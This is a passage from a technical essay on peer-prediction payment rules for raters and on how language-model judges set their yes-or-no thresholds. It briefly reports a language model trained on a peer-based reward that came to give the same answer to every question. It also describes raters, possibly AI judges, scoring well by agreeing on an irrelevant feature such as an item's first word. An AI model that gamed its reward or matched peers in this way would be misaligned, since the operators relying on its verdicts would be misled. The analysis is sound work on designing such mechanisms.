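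In the running example, G(τ) = Φ(0.41τ) and Q(τ) = Φ(0.55τ), which are equal only at zero, so the median is again the only finite threshold that raters can sustain. Frongillo and colleagues show that this holds for any amount of noise in the normal model. They also show that the median is stable and that blind agreement is still an equilibrium but an unstable one.

Suppose the designer announces a threshold of 2.33 to flag the worst 5% of items. A rater whose signal is exactly 2.33 thinks her peer has a 17% chance of flagging. But she expects another rater's signal to be much less extreme, so she expects that rater to put the chance at only about 10%. She therefore strictly prefers to flag, and so do raters with somewhat milder evidence. The best response to a threshold of τ is a threshold of 0.38τ, or 0.89 in this case.

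### A slower drift to the median

Under the score that subtracts chance agreement, the best response was 0.27τ. The truth serum's best response is closer to the current threshold, so the drift is slower. Frongillo and colleagues say in their main text that it is faster, but their Proposition 13 proves that it is slower, and the arithmetic confirms this. The drift is slower because the cut-off is closer to the marginal rater's belief. Under the earlier score, the cut-off was the crowd's flag rate of 5%, and under the truth serum it is the 10% that she expects others to forecast.

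Their analysis doesn't cover the shift that Witkowski and Parkes actually use, which varies with the reference rater's forecast. It gives more weight to cases where that forecast is near 50%. The condition G(τ) = Q(τ) then no longer applies exactly, but a numerical calculation for the running example gives the same destination and a slower journey. So does the original serum, even with an unlimited number of raters:

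| Payment rule | Best response to 2.33 | Items flagged at time 1 | Items flagged at time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement subtracted | 0.62 | 21% | 35% |
| Robust serum, fixed shift | 0.89 | 19% | 32% |
| Robust serum, original shift | 1.28 | 14% | 24% |
| Original serum, very large crowd | 1.56 | 12% | 19% |

All four start at 5%, and one unit of time is again roughly ten rounds. Frongillo and colleagues suggest that a slower drift may give the designer time to notice and restate the standard. The benefit is modest, because even the slowest of these rules more than doubles the number of flags within the first ten rounds.

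### What the forecasts reveal

The forecasts also give the designer something that verdicts alone don't. A forecast is a continuous report, and in the normal model it rises steadily with the rater's signal. If the crowd uses the threshold t and a rater forecasts y, her signal must be

x = 2t + 2.45 Φ⁻¹(y)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. When the crowd uses 2.33, a forecast of 17% means a signal of 2.33. After the crowd has drifted to the median, the same signal produces a forecast of 83%.

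Witkowski and Parkes already infer signals from forecasts in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*. They ask a rater for one forecast before she sees the item and another afterwards, and infer that she saw H if her forecast rose and L if it fell. This inference is correct when signals are binary. With graded evidence, it would bring back the problem of the chance-corrected score, because against a crowd at 2.33 the forecast rises for any signal above 0.62.

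The size of the forecast is more useful than its direction. A designer who wants to flag the worst 5% of items could ignore the verdicts and take the 5% with the highest forecasts, though none of these papers suggests this. As long as all raters are predicting the same crowd, this method picks the same items whether the crowd's threshold is 2.33, 1 or 0, and the designer doesn't need to know the threshold or the noise. Raters who care only about their payments have no reason to distort their forecasts, because using the forecasts this way doesn't change what they are paid.

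He can't tell from the forecasts whether the standard has drifted or the items have changed. If every item became worse by one unit and all the raters knew it, a crowd that kept its threshold at 2.33 would give the same verdicts and forecasts as a crowd that had lowered its threshold to 1.33 on the old items. To tell the two apart, he would have to mix in some items he had already measured another way.

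The designer could also use the forecasts to stop the drift. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) describes a similar mechanism, which recovers the true state from what people expect others to believe, then pays them according to how well their own beliefs fit that state. For yes-or-no verdicts, the designer could pay a rater according to whether the peer's forecast for the item is in the top 5% of other raters' forecasts, instead of whether the peer flagged it. With a cut-off of 17%, her best response is then to draw her line at 2.33, wherever the crowd currently draws its own.

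The designer would still need to know the distribution to choose the cut-off, but the effect of a mistake would no longer grow. If the raters' noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 and the designer assumes 1, the raters flag 2.9% of items instead of 5%, and the rate stays at 2.9%. Under the tuned payment table for matching verdicts, the same mistake led them to stop flagging altogether. Blind agreement would defeat this scheme too, since everyone's honest forecast is zero when nobody ever flags.

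All of this relies heavily on forecasts being precise and comparable across raters. A rater who rounds to the nearest five percentage points blurs her signal by up to about 0.24 near the 5% line. She has little incentive to be more precise, because a forecast that is wrong by five points lowers her score by only 0.0025 on average. If raters disagree about where the crowd's threshold now lies, a forecast of 30% from one doesn't mean the same as 30% from another, and the designer would have to rank each rater's items separately.

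Forecasts are less suitable for checking whether raters used the labels consistently. In *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals*, Radanovic and Faltings (2014) penalize a rater who gives the same answer as a peer but a clearly different forecast. This works if everyone who honestly gives the same answer has similar beliefs. But at a threshold of 2.33, raters with signals of 2.34 and 4 should both flag, and their honest forecasts are 17% and 39%. A rater at 2.32 should pass, but has almost the same forecast as the rater at 2.34. No tolerance for differences between forecasts can therefore separate honest raters from dishonest ones. Radanovic and Faltings avoid the problem for continuous signals by asking raters for the signal itself.

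Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, provide some evidence of what happens when nothing keeps the forecasts accurate. They trained a small language model on true-or-false questions with the original serum as its reward, scoring each answer against 63 others that the model gave to the same question. When they removed the reward for forecasts, leaving only the information score, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. They had predicted trouble, because bad forecasts can make an answer look surprisingly common. This was a single training run, though. Their prompt also asked what percentage of *people* would answer "true", while the reward depended on the model's own other answers. Because the forecast describes a different group, a designer couldn't use the formula above to convert it into a signal.

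## Asking for finer grades or numbers

With yes-or-no verdicts, the payment rule usually determines where raters set the threshold between yes and no. A designer could instead ask raters to give each item a grade or a number, and choose the threshold for flagging items afterwards. Raters' pay would depend only on the raw grades, so the designer's choice of threshold wouldn't affect their incentives. But the designer would still need a payment rule that keeps raters from changing what the grades mean.

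### Correlated Agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule extends easily to grades, where two raters match if they give the same grade. Shnayder and colleagues found a flaw in this extension. A rater who thinks an essay deserves 1 out of 5 will think her peer is more likely than usual to give it a 1, and perhaps also more likely to give it a 2. If both raters report 1 whenever they see a 1 or a 2, they match more often and earn more, even after the deduction for chance agreement.

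Exact matching is safe if every signal makes all the other signals less likely than usual, as when raters say whether an animal in a photo swims, flies or walks. Grades rarely meet this condition. In the data from online courses, only about a third of the questions with three grades met it, and none with four or five did.

Shnayder and colleagues' solution, *Correlated Agreement*, counts some different grades as matches. For each pair of signals i and j, the operator works out

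Δ(i, j) = Pr(i and j on the same item) − Pr(i) · Pr(j)

He then fills in a *score matrix* S, with a 1 wherever Δ is positive and a 0 everywhere else. For five-point essay grades, each grade typically matches itself and its immediate neighbours. The payment is

S(both grades on a shared item) − S(rater's grade on a second item, peer's grade on a third)

The proof extends the one for two signals. Honest raters collect every positive Δ and no negative one, which is the most that any strategies can earn when S contains only zeros and ones. A rater who ignores the items earns zero, because each row and column of Δ adds up to zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this guarantee *informed truthfulness*, meaning that no strategies pay more than honesty and strategies that ignore the items pay strictly less. Some other strategies can pay the same as honesty. For example, if "ape" and "monkey" match the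 same set of labels, a rater can use either word for both animals without earning less.

The operator needs only the signs of the Δs, which he can estimate from the reports. He splits the items in half and scores each half with the matrix estimated from the other, so that a report can't influence the matrix that scores it. The number of items he needs grows with the cube of the number of grades.

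### The boundaries between grades move too

The proof covers a rater who sees one of m grades and considers reporting another. A rater with a real-valued signal can also shift the boundary between two grades, which changes the Δs. Recent work still tends to leave out such shifts. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), for example, raters receive one of finitely many signals and report from the same set.

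Frongillo and colleagues analyse Correlated Agreement with real-valued signals and m grades separated by m − 1 thresholds. A rater whose signal falls exactly on a threshold must expect the same pay from the grades on either side. They fix the score matrix in advance because the signs of the Δs depend on the thresholds that raters currently use. Re-estimating the matrix wouldn't remove these conditions, since any thresholds that raters kept using would also have to be an equilibrium under the new matrix.

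The first case is exact matching, where the score matrix is the *identity matrix*, with ones only on the diagonal. Suppose the designer in the running example asks for three grades, with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5. A rater with a signal of 0.45 should give the middle grade. She thinks the peer will give that grade with probability 31%, against 28% for a random item, so it earns her 0.036 on average. But the top grade would earn her 0.049, because she thinks the peer will give it with probability 41%, against 36% for a random item. Her best response is to move the thresholds to about ±0.37, which cuts the middle grade's share from 28% of items to 21%. As raters keep adjusting, the middle grade disappears and they again split items at the median.

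The middle grade can stay in use if raters are accurate enough. Frongillo and colleagues measure accuracy by *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of a rater's noise and equals 1 in the running example. With three grades, a stable pair of separate thresholds exists only above a precision of 3/2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.6 between raters. Frongillo and colleagues put these thresholds near −0.5 and 0.5 at a precision of 2, but solving their equilibrium condition gives −0.39 and 0.39. The thresholds reach ±0.5 only at a precision of about 3.

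Four grades require a precision of 4, or a correlation of 0.8, and this requirement rises roughly with the square of the number of grades. Even accurate raters can stop using a grade if they start from the wrong thresholds. Besides the equilibrium with the full set of thresholds, there are stable equilibria in which nobody uses one of the extreme grades and everyone splits items between the others at zero. Frongillo and colleagues never found more than one stable set of thresholds that kept all the grades.

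The alternative is to count neighbouring grades as matches, using a *tridiagonal* matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and directly beside it. This fails with three grades because the middle grade matches every grade. After the deduction it always earns zero, so raters do better by reporting one of the other two.

With four grades it works even for noisy raters. Grades 3 and 4 pay the same unless the peer gives a 2, which matches a 3 but not a 4. So a rater on the boundary between them must think a 2 is as likely for this item as for a random one. In the running example this happens at a signal of 0.73, where both probabilities are 20%. A rater with a higher signal thinks a 2 is less likely than usual and prefers to give a 4. The thresholds are −0.73, 0 and 0.73, and Frongillo and colleagues find that raters always converge on them.

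### Drawing the line afterwards

Frongillo and colleagues turn these results into a method they call *report mapping*:

1. The designer chooses a number of grades and a fixed score matrix.
2. Raters submit grades, and he pays them by Correlated Agreement.
3. He picks one of the thresholds that raters have settled on, and converts every grade above it to H and every grade below it to L.

With exact matching, three grades and a precision of 2, he can flag either 63% or 37% of items. With the tridiagonal matrix and four grades in the running example, he can flag about 70%, 50% or 30%. With yes-or-no reports under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, his only option was to flag 50%.

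He still can't flag the worst 5%. If he announces that a 4 means a signal above 2.33, raters do best to give a 4 to anything above about 0.73. Adding grades moves the strictest line outwards, but in large steps. Solving the same conditions for the running example gives these options:

| Grades | Thresholds at or above zero | Share of items above each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 0.73 | 50%, 30% |
| 5 | 0.33, 1.32 | 41%, 18% |
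| 6 | 0, 0.65, 2.08 | 50%, 32%, 7% |
| 7 | 0.31, 1.23, 3.42 | 41%, 19%, 0.8% |

Each positive threshold has a matching negative one. Eight grades give almost the same thresholds as six, plus a grade at each end that raters rarely use. The closest he can get to 5% is therefore 7%, with six grades. That might be good enough for a review queue, but he has little control over the figure, since the next option is 18%.

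The method is much less sensitive to mistakes about the raters than a tuned payment table is. If their noise has a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the top grade of four covers 31% of items instead of 30%, and the top grade of six covers 5.8% instead of 7.1%. Under the tuned table for yes-or-no reports, the same mistake led raters to stop flagging. The designer can also read the shares directly from the grades without knowing the distribution. If he dislikes the shares, however, he can change only the number of grades or the matrix. Frongillo and colleagues leave matrices suited to skewed or clustered signals for future work.

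### Asking for the number itself

A designer who wants to choose the threshold freely could ask raters to report their signals as numbers. Miller and colleagues' logarithmic payment makes honest reporting a strict equilibrium if the operator knows the distribution, but the scale of the numbers can drift just as a threshold can.

Suppose that everyone in the running example multiplies their signal by 0.9 before reporting it. A rater with signal x then expects her peer to report 0.45x. If she reports r, the operator forecasts a peer report centred on r/2, so she does best to report 0.9x, like everyone else. Any scale that all raters share is an equilibrium, so the payment gives them no reason to return to the announced one.

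If the operator overestimates the correlation between raters, the numbers they report shrink. For example, with a noise of 1.2 the correlation is 0.41, but an operator who assumes a noise of 1 uses 0.5. A rater's best report is then 0.82x if her peers are honest, and 0.67x if they report 0.82x too. If a tenth of the raters switch to their best report in each round, the numbers fall to about a sixth of their honest size after a hundred rounds. If the operator underestimates the correlation, the numbers grow without limit.

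This kind of drift does less damage than a moving threshold because it preserves the order of the items. A designer who flags the highest 5% of the numbers still gets the items he wants, at least until raters start rounding very small numbers to zero. But he can no longer apply an absolute standard, such as flagging everything above 2.33.

Other mechanisms require the operator to know less. Radanovic and Faltings's 2014 mechanism, which penalizes similar signals paired with different forecasts, works even if the operator doesn't know the prior. But the raters must share a prior, and it must be smooth enough that similar signals lead to similar forecasts, as bell curves are. Raters also have to describe a whole distribution of other people's numbers, which is much more work than giving a verdict.

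Schoenebeck and Yu (2020), in *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, ask only for the signal. Their payment uses the ratio

L(x, y) = (density of x and y on the same item) / (density of x and y on unrelated items)

In one version, a rater earns 1 + ln L for the two reports on a shared item, minus L for two reports on unrelated items. Honest raters in the running example earn 0.14 per item on average, and no other strategy earns more. Correlated Agreement achieves the same with grades, but its score matrix records only whether two grades go together, while this payment depends on how strongly two numbers go together.

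The deduction also lowers everyone's pay if the crowd shrinks or stretches its numbers, so raters who can only rescale their reports return to the honest scale. But if the operator assumes a noise of 1 when it is really 1.2, these raters settle at 0.79 of the honest scale. A threshold of 2.33 would then flag 3% of items, while flagging the items with the highest 5% of the numbers would still work.

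This assumes that the operator starts with a formula for L. Schoenebeck and Yu's main contribution is to let him learn L from the reports instead. The guarantee is then approximate, with an error that shrinks as the number of items grows. If he knows that the signals follow a bell curve, he has to learn only a few quantities, but without a known family of distributions he may need far more data. An L learned from the reports also doesn't fix what each number means. If the crowd has been halving its numbers, the operator learns the L for halved numbers, and under that L halving is the best strategy. In general, raters earn as much from any consistent relabelling of the signals as from honesty, so long as different signals keep different labels.

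### Scoring probabilities without an answer key

Numbers on a private scale need a shared convention, but a probability has a fixed meaning if the question has a true answer. A rater's claim that a post is 30% likely to be harmful could be tested against an answer key. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2020) shows how to score such claims when the operator has only a flawed key.

Let S(q, y) be a proper scoring rule for the forecast q, where the true answer y is 1 for a bad item and 0 for a good one. The operator can't see y, but he has a noisy answer z with two known error rates. It misses bad items with probability e⁺ and wrongly flags good ones with probability e⁻. He pays

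R(q, 1) = [(1 − e⁻) S(q, 1) − e⁺ S(q, 0)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

R(q, 0) = [(1 − e⁺) S(q, 0) − e⁻ S(q, 1)] / (1 − e⁺ − e⁻)

If the item is bad, z is 1 with probability 1 − e⁺ and 0 with probability e⁺. Weighting the two payments by these probabilities cancels the S(q, 0) terms, so the average payment is S(q, 1). If the item is good, the average payment is S(q, 0). The rater therefore earns on average what she would have earned with a perfect key, and honesty is best for the same reason as it would be with that key.

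The operator gets z from a peer by taking the peer's reported probability and tossing a coin with that chance of coming up 1. To find the error rates, he counts how often one, two and three peers' coins come up 1 for the same item. As an invented example, suppose that 5% of items are bad and that a peer's coin flags 80% of bad items and 10% of good ones. Then

- one coin comes up 1 for 13.5% of items (α)
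- two coins both do for 4.15% (β)
- three coins all do for about 2.66% (γ).

The operator can calculate the two flag rates from these three frequencies. Their sum is (γ − αβ)/(β − α²), which is 0.9, and their product is (αγ − β²)/(β − α²), which is 0.08, so the rates must be 0.8 and 0.1. He also needs to know whether more or less than half of the items are bad. Otherwise he couldn't distinguish honest raters from raters who all report the opposite of what they believe.

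With enough raters and items, honesty is a dominant strategy, and strictly so whenever the peers' reports are informative. Liu and colleagues define strategies in terms of beliefs, so raters' evidence can be arbitrarily fine. There is no longer a mismatch between rich signals and coarse reports, and the designer can flag items above any chosen probability, such as 50% or 20%.

### When there is no sharp truth

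The guarantee requires peers' errors to be independent given the true answer, as they are in the earlier example, where raters see evidence around −1 for harmless posts and +1 for harmful ones. With 5% of posts harmful and a noise of 0.5, a rater who sees evidence of 0.37 honestly reports 50%, so the designer can set the cutoff there. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule moved the cutoff down to zero.

The assumption fails in the running example, where badness is a matter of degree. Let "bad" mean that the component all raters share is among the worst 5%. Raters then also agree about *how* bad an item is, which makes their errors on borderline items go together. Even with unlimited data from honest raters, the operator would conclude that 10% of items are bad, twice the real share. If her peers are honest, a rater's best reports under his payments are far too high:

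| Rater's signal | Honest probability that the item is bad | Best report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 19% |
| 2.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 42% | 70% |

Knowing the true error rates wouldn't let the operator fix this. The rater at 2.33 would still do best to report 43%, because she knows that the item is close to the line, whichever side it is on. A peer's chance of flagging it therefore differs from the average for bad or good items.

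Liu and colleagues argue that if raters share side information, no mechanism can elicit honest forecasts of the truth without access to the truth itself. This applies to a panel of AI judges with the same blind spots.

The payments are also noisy. The gap between a rater's two possible payments is 1/(1 − e⁺ − e⁻) times as large as it would be with a perfect key. This factor is 1.4 in the invented example, but it would be nearly five with the noisy answer from the running example, which catches only 24% of bad items and wrongly flags 4% of good ones.

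Liu and colleagues tested surrogate scores on 14 datasets of forecasts and quiz answers whose correct answers were known. They compared each person's surrogate score with the score that the correct answers would have given. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in nine datasets with the Brier and logarithmic rules, but in none with Correlated Agreement. They note that the comparison is unfair because Correlated Agreement has a different goal. The test shows how well surrogate scores measure accuracy, but not how they affect what people report, because nobody had paid these people by surrogate scores.

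*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a live project that collected people's confidence in scientific claims and used surrogate scores for claims that would never be resolved. The organizers acknowledge that, without true answers, they can't say much about whether they identified the best experts.

### Waiting for a better-informed peer

Instead of correcting for a peer's errors, an operator can choose a peer who makes fewer of them. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, have forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and adds her own probability that the answer is yes. After every forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last forecast then stands in for the truth. If it is r, a forecaster who moved the market from q₀ to q earns

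r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

Each forecaster is paid for moving the market towards the final forecast, except the last few, who get a flat fee. Because the market closes at a random time, a forecaster doesn't know, when she reports, whether she will be one of the last few.

This payment would fail with an ordinary peer. If the peer can't see the rater's forecast, the rater earns the most by predicting the peer's opinion, which means hedging towards the prior. If the peer can see it, the rater may gain by exaggerating, because two confident forecasts that roughly agree pay more than two uncertain ones that agree exactly. Srinivasan and colleagues show that both incentives weaken as the peer gathers more independent evidence that the rater hasn't seen.

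The running example shows the hedging. Let "bad" again mean that the shared component is among the worst 5%. A rater with a signal of 2.33 honestly thinks the item is bad with probability 24.9%. If she is paid against a peer who can't see her forecast, her best report depends on how many raters' signals that peer knows:

| Signals the peer knows | Rater's best report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 20.2% |
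| 20 | 23.4% |
| 100 | 24.6% |

The raters' errors here aren't independent given the true answer, which violates one of the paper's assumptions, as it did one of the assumptions in Liu and colleagues' paper. This dependence matters less here because a peer with a hundred signals practically knows the shared component, and therefore knows whether the item is bad.

The number of signals the peer needs for exact honesty depends on how fine the raters' evidence is. Srinivasan and colleagues assume finitely many signals, and their formula uses the smallest gap between any two, measured as the difference between their log-likelihood ratios. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand, every signal has at least a 5% chance under either answer, and the signals' distributions under the two answers overlap by 90% on the paper's measure. The formula then guarantees strict honesty if the peer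 has 83 further signals when the smallest gap is 1, 127 when it is 0.1, and 171 when it is 0.01. These are worst-case figures, so fewer may be enough in practice.

Real-valued signals can be arbitrarily close together, so no finite number of signals guarantees strict honesty. The paper instead bounds how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting, and this bound shrinks as the peer sees more. It still assumes that no signal is overwhelmingly strong evidence for either answer, which fails for signals drawn from a bell curve because they can be arbitrarily strong evidence. In practice, a rater who can gain almost nothing by saying 23.4% instead of 24.9% is unlikely to misreport.

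The market also needs dozens of participants for every question, and they must share a prior, update on it correctly, and be able to work out from each earlier forecast what that forecaster saw. It could suit a few important questions that many informed people are willing to study, such as whether a policy worked. In a long queue where each item gets two or three reviewers, the peer would know too little for the payment to elicit honest probabilities.

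## How people and language models turn evidence into a verdict

The analysis so far assumes that a rater compares her evidence with a threshold, and moves the threshold when another one pays better. Psychologists have long used a similar model of yes-or-no judgement. In *signal detection theory*, an observer says yes when her evidence passes a cutoff, which psychologists call the *criterion*. The theory separates her readiness to say yes from her *sensitivity*, which is her ability to tell the two kinds of item apart. It calculates both from the share of bad items she flags (the hit rate) and the share of good items she flags (the false-alarm rate):

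sensitivity d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(hit rate) + Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that she is reluctant to flag.

In the running example, an item counts as bad if the component all raters share is among the worst 5%. A rater who follows the announced threshold of 2.33 flags 40% of bad items and 3% of good ones, so c is 1.1. If her threshold drifts to the median, she flags 97% of bad items and nearly half of the good ones, and c falls to −0.9. Her measured sensitivity, d′, also rises from 1.6 to 2.0, even though she sees the same evidence. The formula assumes that the evidence for good and bad items follows bell curves of equal width, which isn't true when badness is a matter of degree. A modest change in d′ therefore doesn't prove that a rater has become better or worse at telling good items from bad ones.

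### People move their thresholds unpaid

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout, while for the other, that share began to fall after the first 200 dots and dropped in steps to 6%. The first group judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning, but the second group started calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue.

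The same thing happened when 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals, a task much closer to content review. When clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching while telling them that it cures itching. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* (Speerforck, Jürgensen and colleagues, 2024) used the same design with 138 students and descriptions of people's behaviour, and found a small shift in the same direction, with only modest statistical support (p = 0.02).

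Incentives to resist the shift helped only a little. Levari and colleagues told some students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered $10 to the five most consistent. These students still shifted, but the estimated effect was about 30% smaller than among students given neither the instruction nor the bonus. The instruction alone didn't help.

Payments that subtract chance agreement would reinforce this habit because they push raters towards the median. When bad items become rare, the median moves towards harmless ones.

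Feedback can reverse the habit. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) repeated the dot task online and analysed 51 people who each did it once with feedback after every dot and once without. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called more dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Their sensitivity hardly changed. The authors suggest that people without feedback notice they are rarely saying yes and compensate, while people with feedback notice their false alarms.

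Neither experiment tested peer-based pay, which falls between these conditions because it tells a rater whether a peer agreed but not whether she was right. When a rater flags an item at the 5% threshold, her peer will disagree 83% of the time, and she could easily take these disagreements for false alarms. If she learns from them, she will become more reluctant to flag, as the theory predicts for plain agreement payments.

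A learning algorithm may not show the same habit as people. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network to sort numbers into two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. In an unbalanced test, the network correctly classified only 61% of the numbers in the rare category but nearly all of those in the common one. It had learned from correct answers, so its result resembles that of the people who received feedback. But the network was far simpler than a language model.

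### Where a language model draws the line

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next *token* (a word or part of one). For a one-word verdict, the natural measure of how strongly the model favors "yes" is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". If the operator always takes the more probable word, the verdict is yes when the log-odds are above a threshold of zero. If the operator samples at random according to the probabilities, the threshold is no longer sharp, and log-odds of 0.5 produce a yes 62% of the time.

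A setting called *temperature* controls this randomness. For a single word, it only makes the threshold sharper or more blurred. But across 168,000 trials with three models, Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, found that temperature affected both the criterion and the sensitivity, because it also changed the answers the models produced.

Many language-model judges write a rationale before the verdict. The language model samples each word based on the words before it, so two runs on the same item can produce different arguments and reach different verdicts. Because separate judges sample independently, this adds the kind of noise that the normal model already includes.

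The threshold at zero log-odds doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of evidence. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six open-weight models, before and after the training that turned them into assistants, whether German texts came from a human or an AI. In 23 of 36 test conditions, a model gave the same answer for more than 95% of the texts. Before that training, OLMo 2 called 89% of short chat messages AI-written when the question named the two options in one order, and none when the order was reversed.

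Telling the models how common AI texts were also moved their thresholds, but by the wrong amount. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so an ideal observer's log-odds rise by ln 16, or 2.77. The untrained models moved by 6% to 51% of this amount. After training, five of the six moved by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. An operator who tells an AI judge that 5% of posts are harmful therefore can't assume it will flag close to 5% of them.

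Newer language-model judges don't seem much steadier than older ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve tests of bias. Averaged over the tests, the median of five 2026 judges changed 9.7 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain, compared with 8.7 for the much older GPT-4o.

Even text that contains no new evidence can shift an AI judge's threshold. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations came with an account of how carefully another AI had checked them. When the reviews had no labels saying which restaurant they described, the longest account raised the rate at which the judges rejected correct recommendations from 39% to 60%. Three open-weight models were the most affected:

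| Judge | Correct work rejected, no account | Correct work rejected, longest account | Fall in stated confidence when wrongly rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 0.5 points |
| minimax-m2.5 | 53% | 75% | 6.6 points |
| gemma-3-27b | 37% | 58% | 15.7 points |

The last column compares wrong rejections with correct acceptances on a scale from 0 to 100. Two Claude models also rejected correct work more often, by 8 and 11 percentage points, but the trend was too small to be clear with only 19 tasks.

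Chen and colleagues conclude that the accounts changed the judges' criterion but not their sensitivity. The conclusion about sensitivity depends on about four errors. The judges missed about four of 285 errors without an account and none with the longest account. If they had still missed four, d′ would have fallen from 2.4 to about 1.9 instead of staying about the same.

### Is there a graded signal behind the verdict?

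Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked 44 open models whether a tool would help in a given situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. A fixed rule scored the evidence in each question from −3 to 3, according to how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. In most of the models whose criterion they could measure well, the share of yes answers jumped between −1 and 0 but was nearly flat on either side. No model answered yes reliably more often at 3 than at 1.

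The models seem to behave more like raters with binary signals, as the older proofs assume, than like raters with real-valued ones. But they saw words such as "slightly" and "dangerously", not the score, and they gave different answers to some questions with the same score. The typical model answered yes for only about half of the helpful actions, so something other than the score determined which ones.

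Laubrock's measurements suggest that the verdicts are based on a graded quantity. Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation of the trained models' log-odds was typically between 0.6 and 2.9. A judge with log-odds just above zero gives the same verdict as one with log-odds of 3, as raters do in the real-valued model.

The graded quantity may not track the right evidence, though. A simple classifier using the models' internal states separated human from AI texts well, with a median d′ of 1.35 even for short chat messages, but the models' own answers often did no better than chance. Several models ranked human texts as *more* AI-like than AI texts. Unless training changes which evidence reaches the verdict, a payment rule can act only on the evidence that already does.

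Stated confidence sometimes preserves information that the verdict loses. In a pilot for the same paper, four commercial models judged whether chat messages were written by AI, and none identified more than 16% of the AI-written messages with any of five prompts. But Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked an AI message above a human one 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's threshold for calling a message AI was far too strict, and an operator could have used the ratings to identify many of the AI messages. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings did worse than guessing, at 20% to 34%.

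This matters for the methods that ask raters for forecasts or finer grades, because they need numbers that rise with the evidence. Qwen3-next-80b, for example, gave an average confidence of 94.4 when it wrongly rejected correct work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it, so an operator could not have used its confidence to spot the errors.

### Errors that judges share

Several guarantees, including those of Kong's ranking theorem and Liu and colleagues' surrogate scores, require raters' errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33%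 expected if they picked at random among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, which explains part of the gap. If one of three wrong options attracted three-quarters of all errors, two models that made their errors independently would still give the same wrong answer on about 59% of the questions they both missed. This is still a problem for peer prediction, because a rater who knows that an option is tempting can predict her peer's mistake, whether or not the two learned it from the same data.

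Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. They note that Goel and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with another measure. When one model marked another's answers, it overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted mistakes that it also made. The panels of judges described at the beginning showed the same loss of independence in 2026.

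Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to graded evidence. Two models of average accuracy from different companies made errors that correlated at about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because they measured every model's error against the same human rating. If that rating is too harsh, both models appear too generous.

The threshold results for the normal model still hold when raters share errors, because those errors are part of the component that all raters perceive alike. But the normal model gives every pair of raters the same correlation, and some pairs of language models are more alike than others. On the larger leaderboard, agreement on errors was 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company, and another 8 points higher for models that shared a base architecture. When correlations differ between pairs,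 a judge's best verdict can depend on which models are likely to be its peers.

### Agreeing on the first word

Raters can also agree by using something unrelated to quality, such as an essay's first word, which all of its raters can see. Suppose they all report H if that word begins with a letter from A to M, and that half of the essays have such a first word.

Two such raters always agree on a shared essay and agree half the time on unrelated ones. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, each earns 0.5 per item, three times what honest raters earn at the median in the normal model. Under Kong's determinant mechanism, they earn nine times what those honest raters earn. Subtracting chance agreement doesn't catch them, because their verdicts vary with the item. Shuffling the items doesn't catch them either, because each essay keeps its first word.

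The proofs that no strategy earns more than honest reporting don't cover reports that depend on the first word, because they assume a report depends only on the rater's signal and perhaps on chance. If we count the first word as part of the signal, raters again have more possible signals than possible reports, and they earn the most by basing their reports on whichever feature they can agree on most reliably.

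Frongillo and colleagues think that designers can't fully rule this out, and that categories and other details attached to an item may influence well-meaning raters too. The problem can arise without collusion, and language models may be especially prone to it because they learn from similar text. In Laubrock's chat messages, trained models from three developers associated long words and frequent nouns with AI authorship, although in these messages such features indicated human authorship. A panel of these models could earn good peer scores while ranking the messages backwards.

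### Raters with different standards

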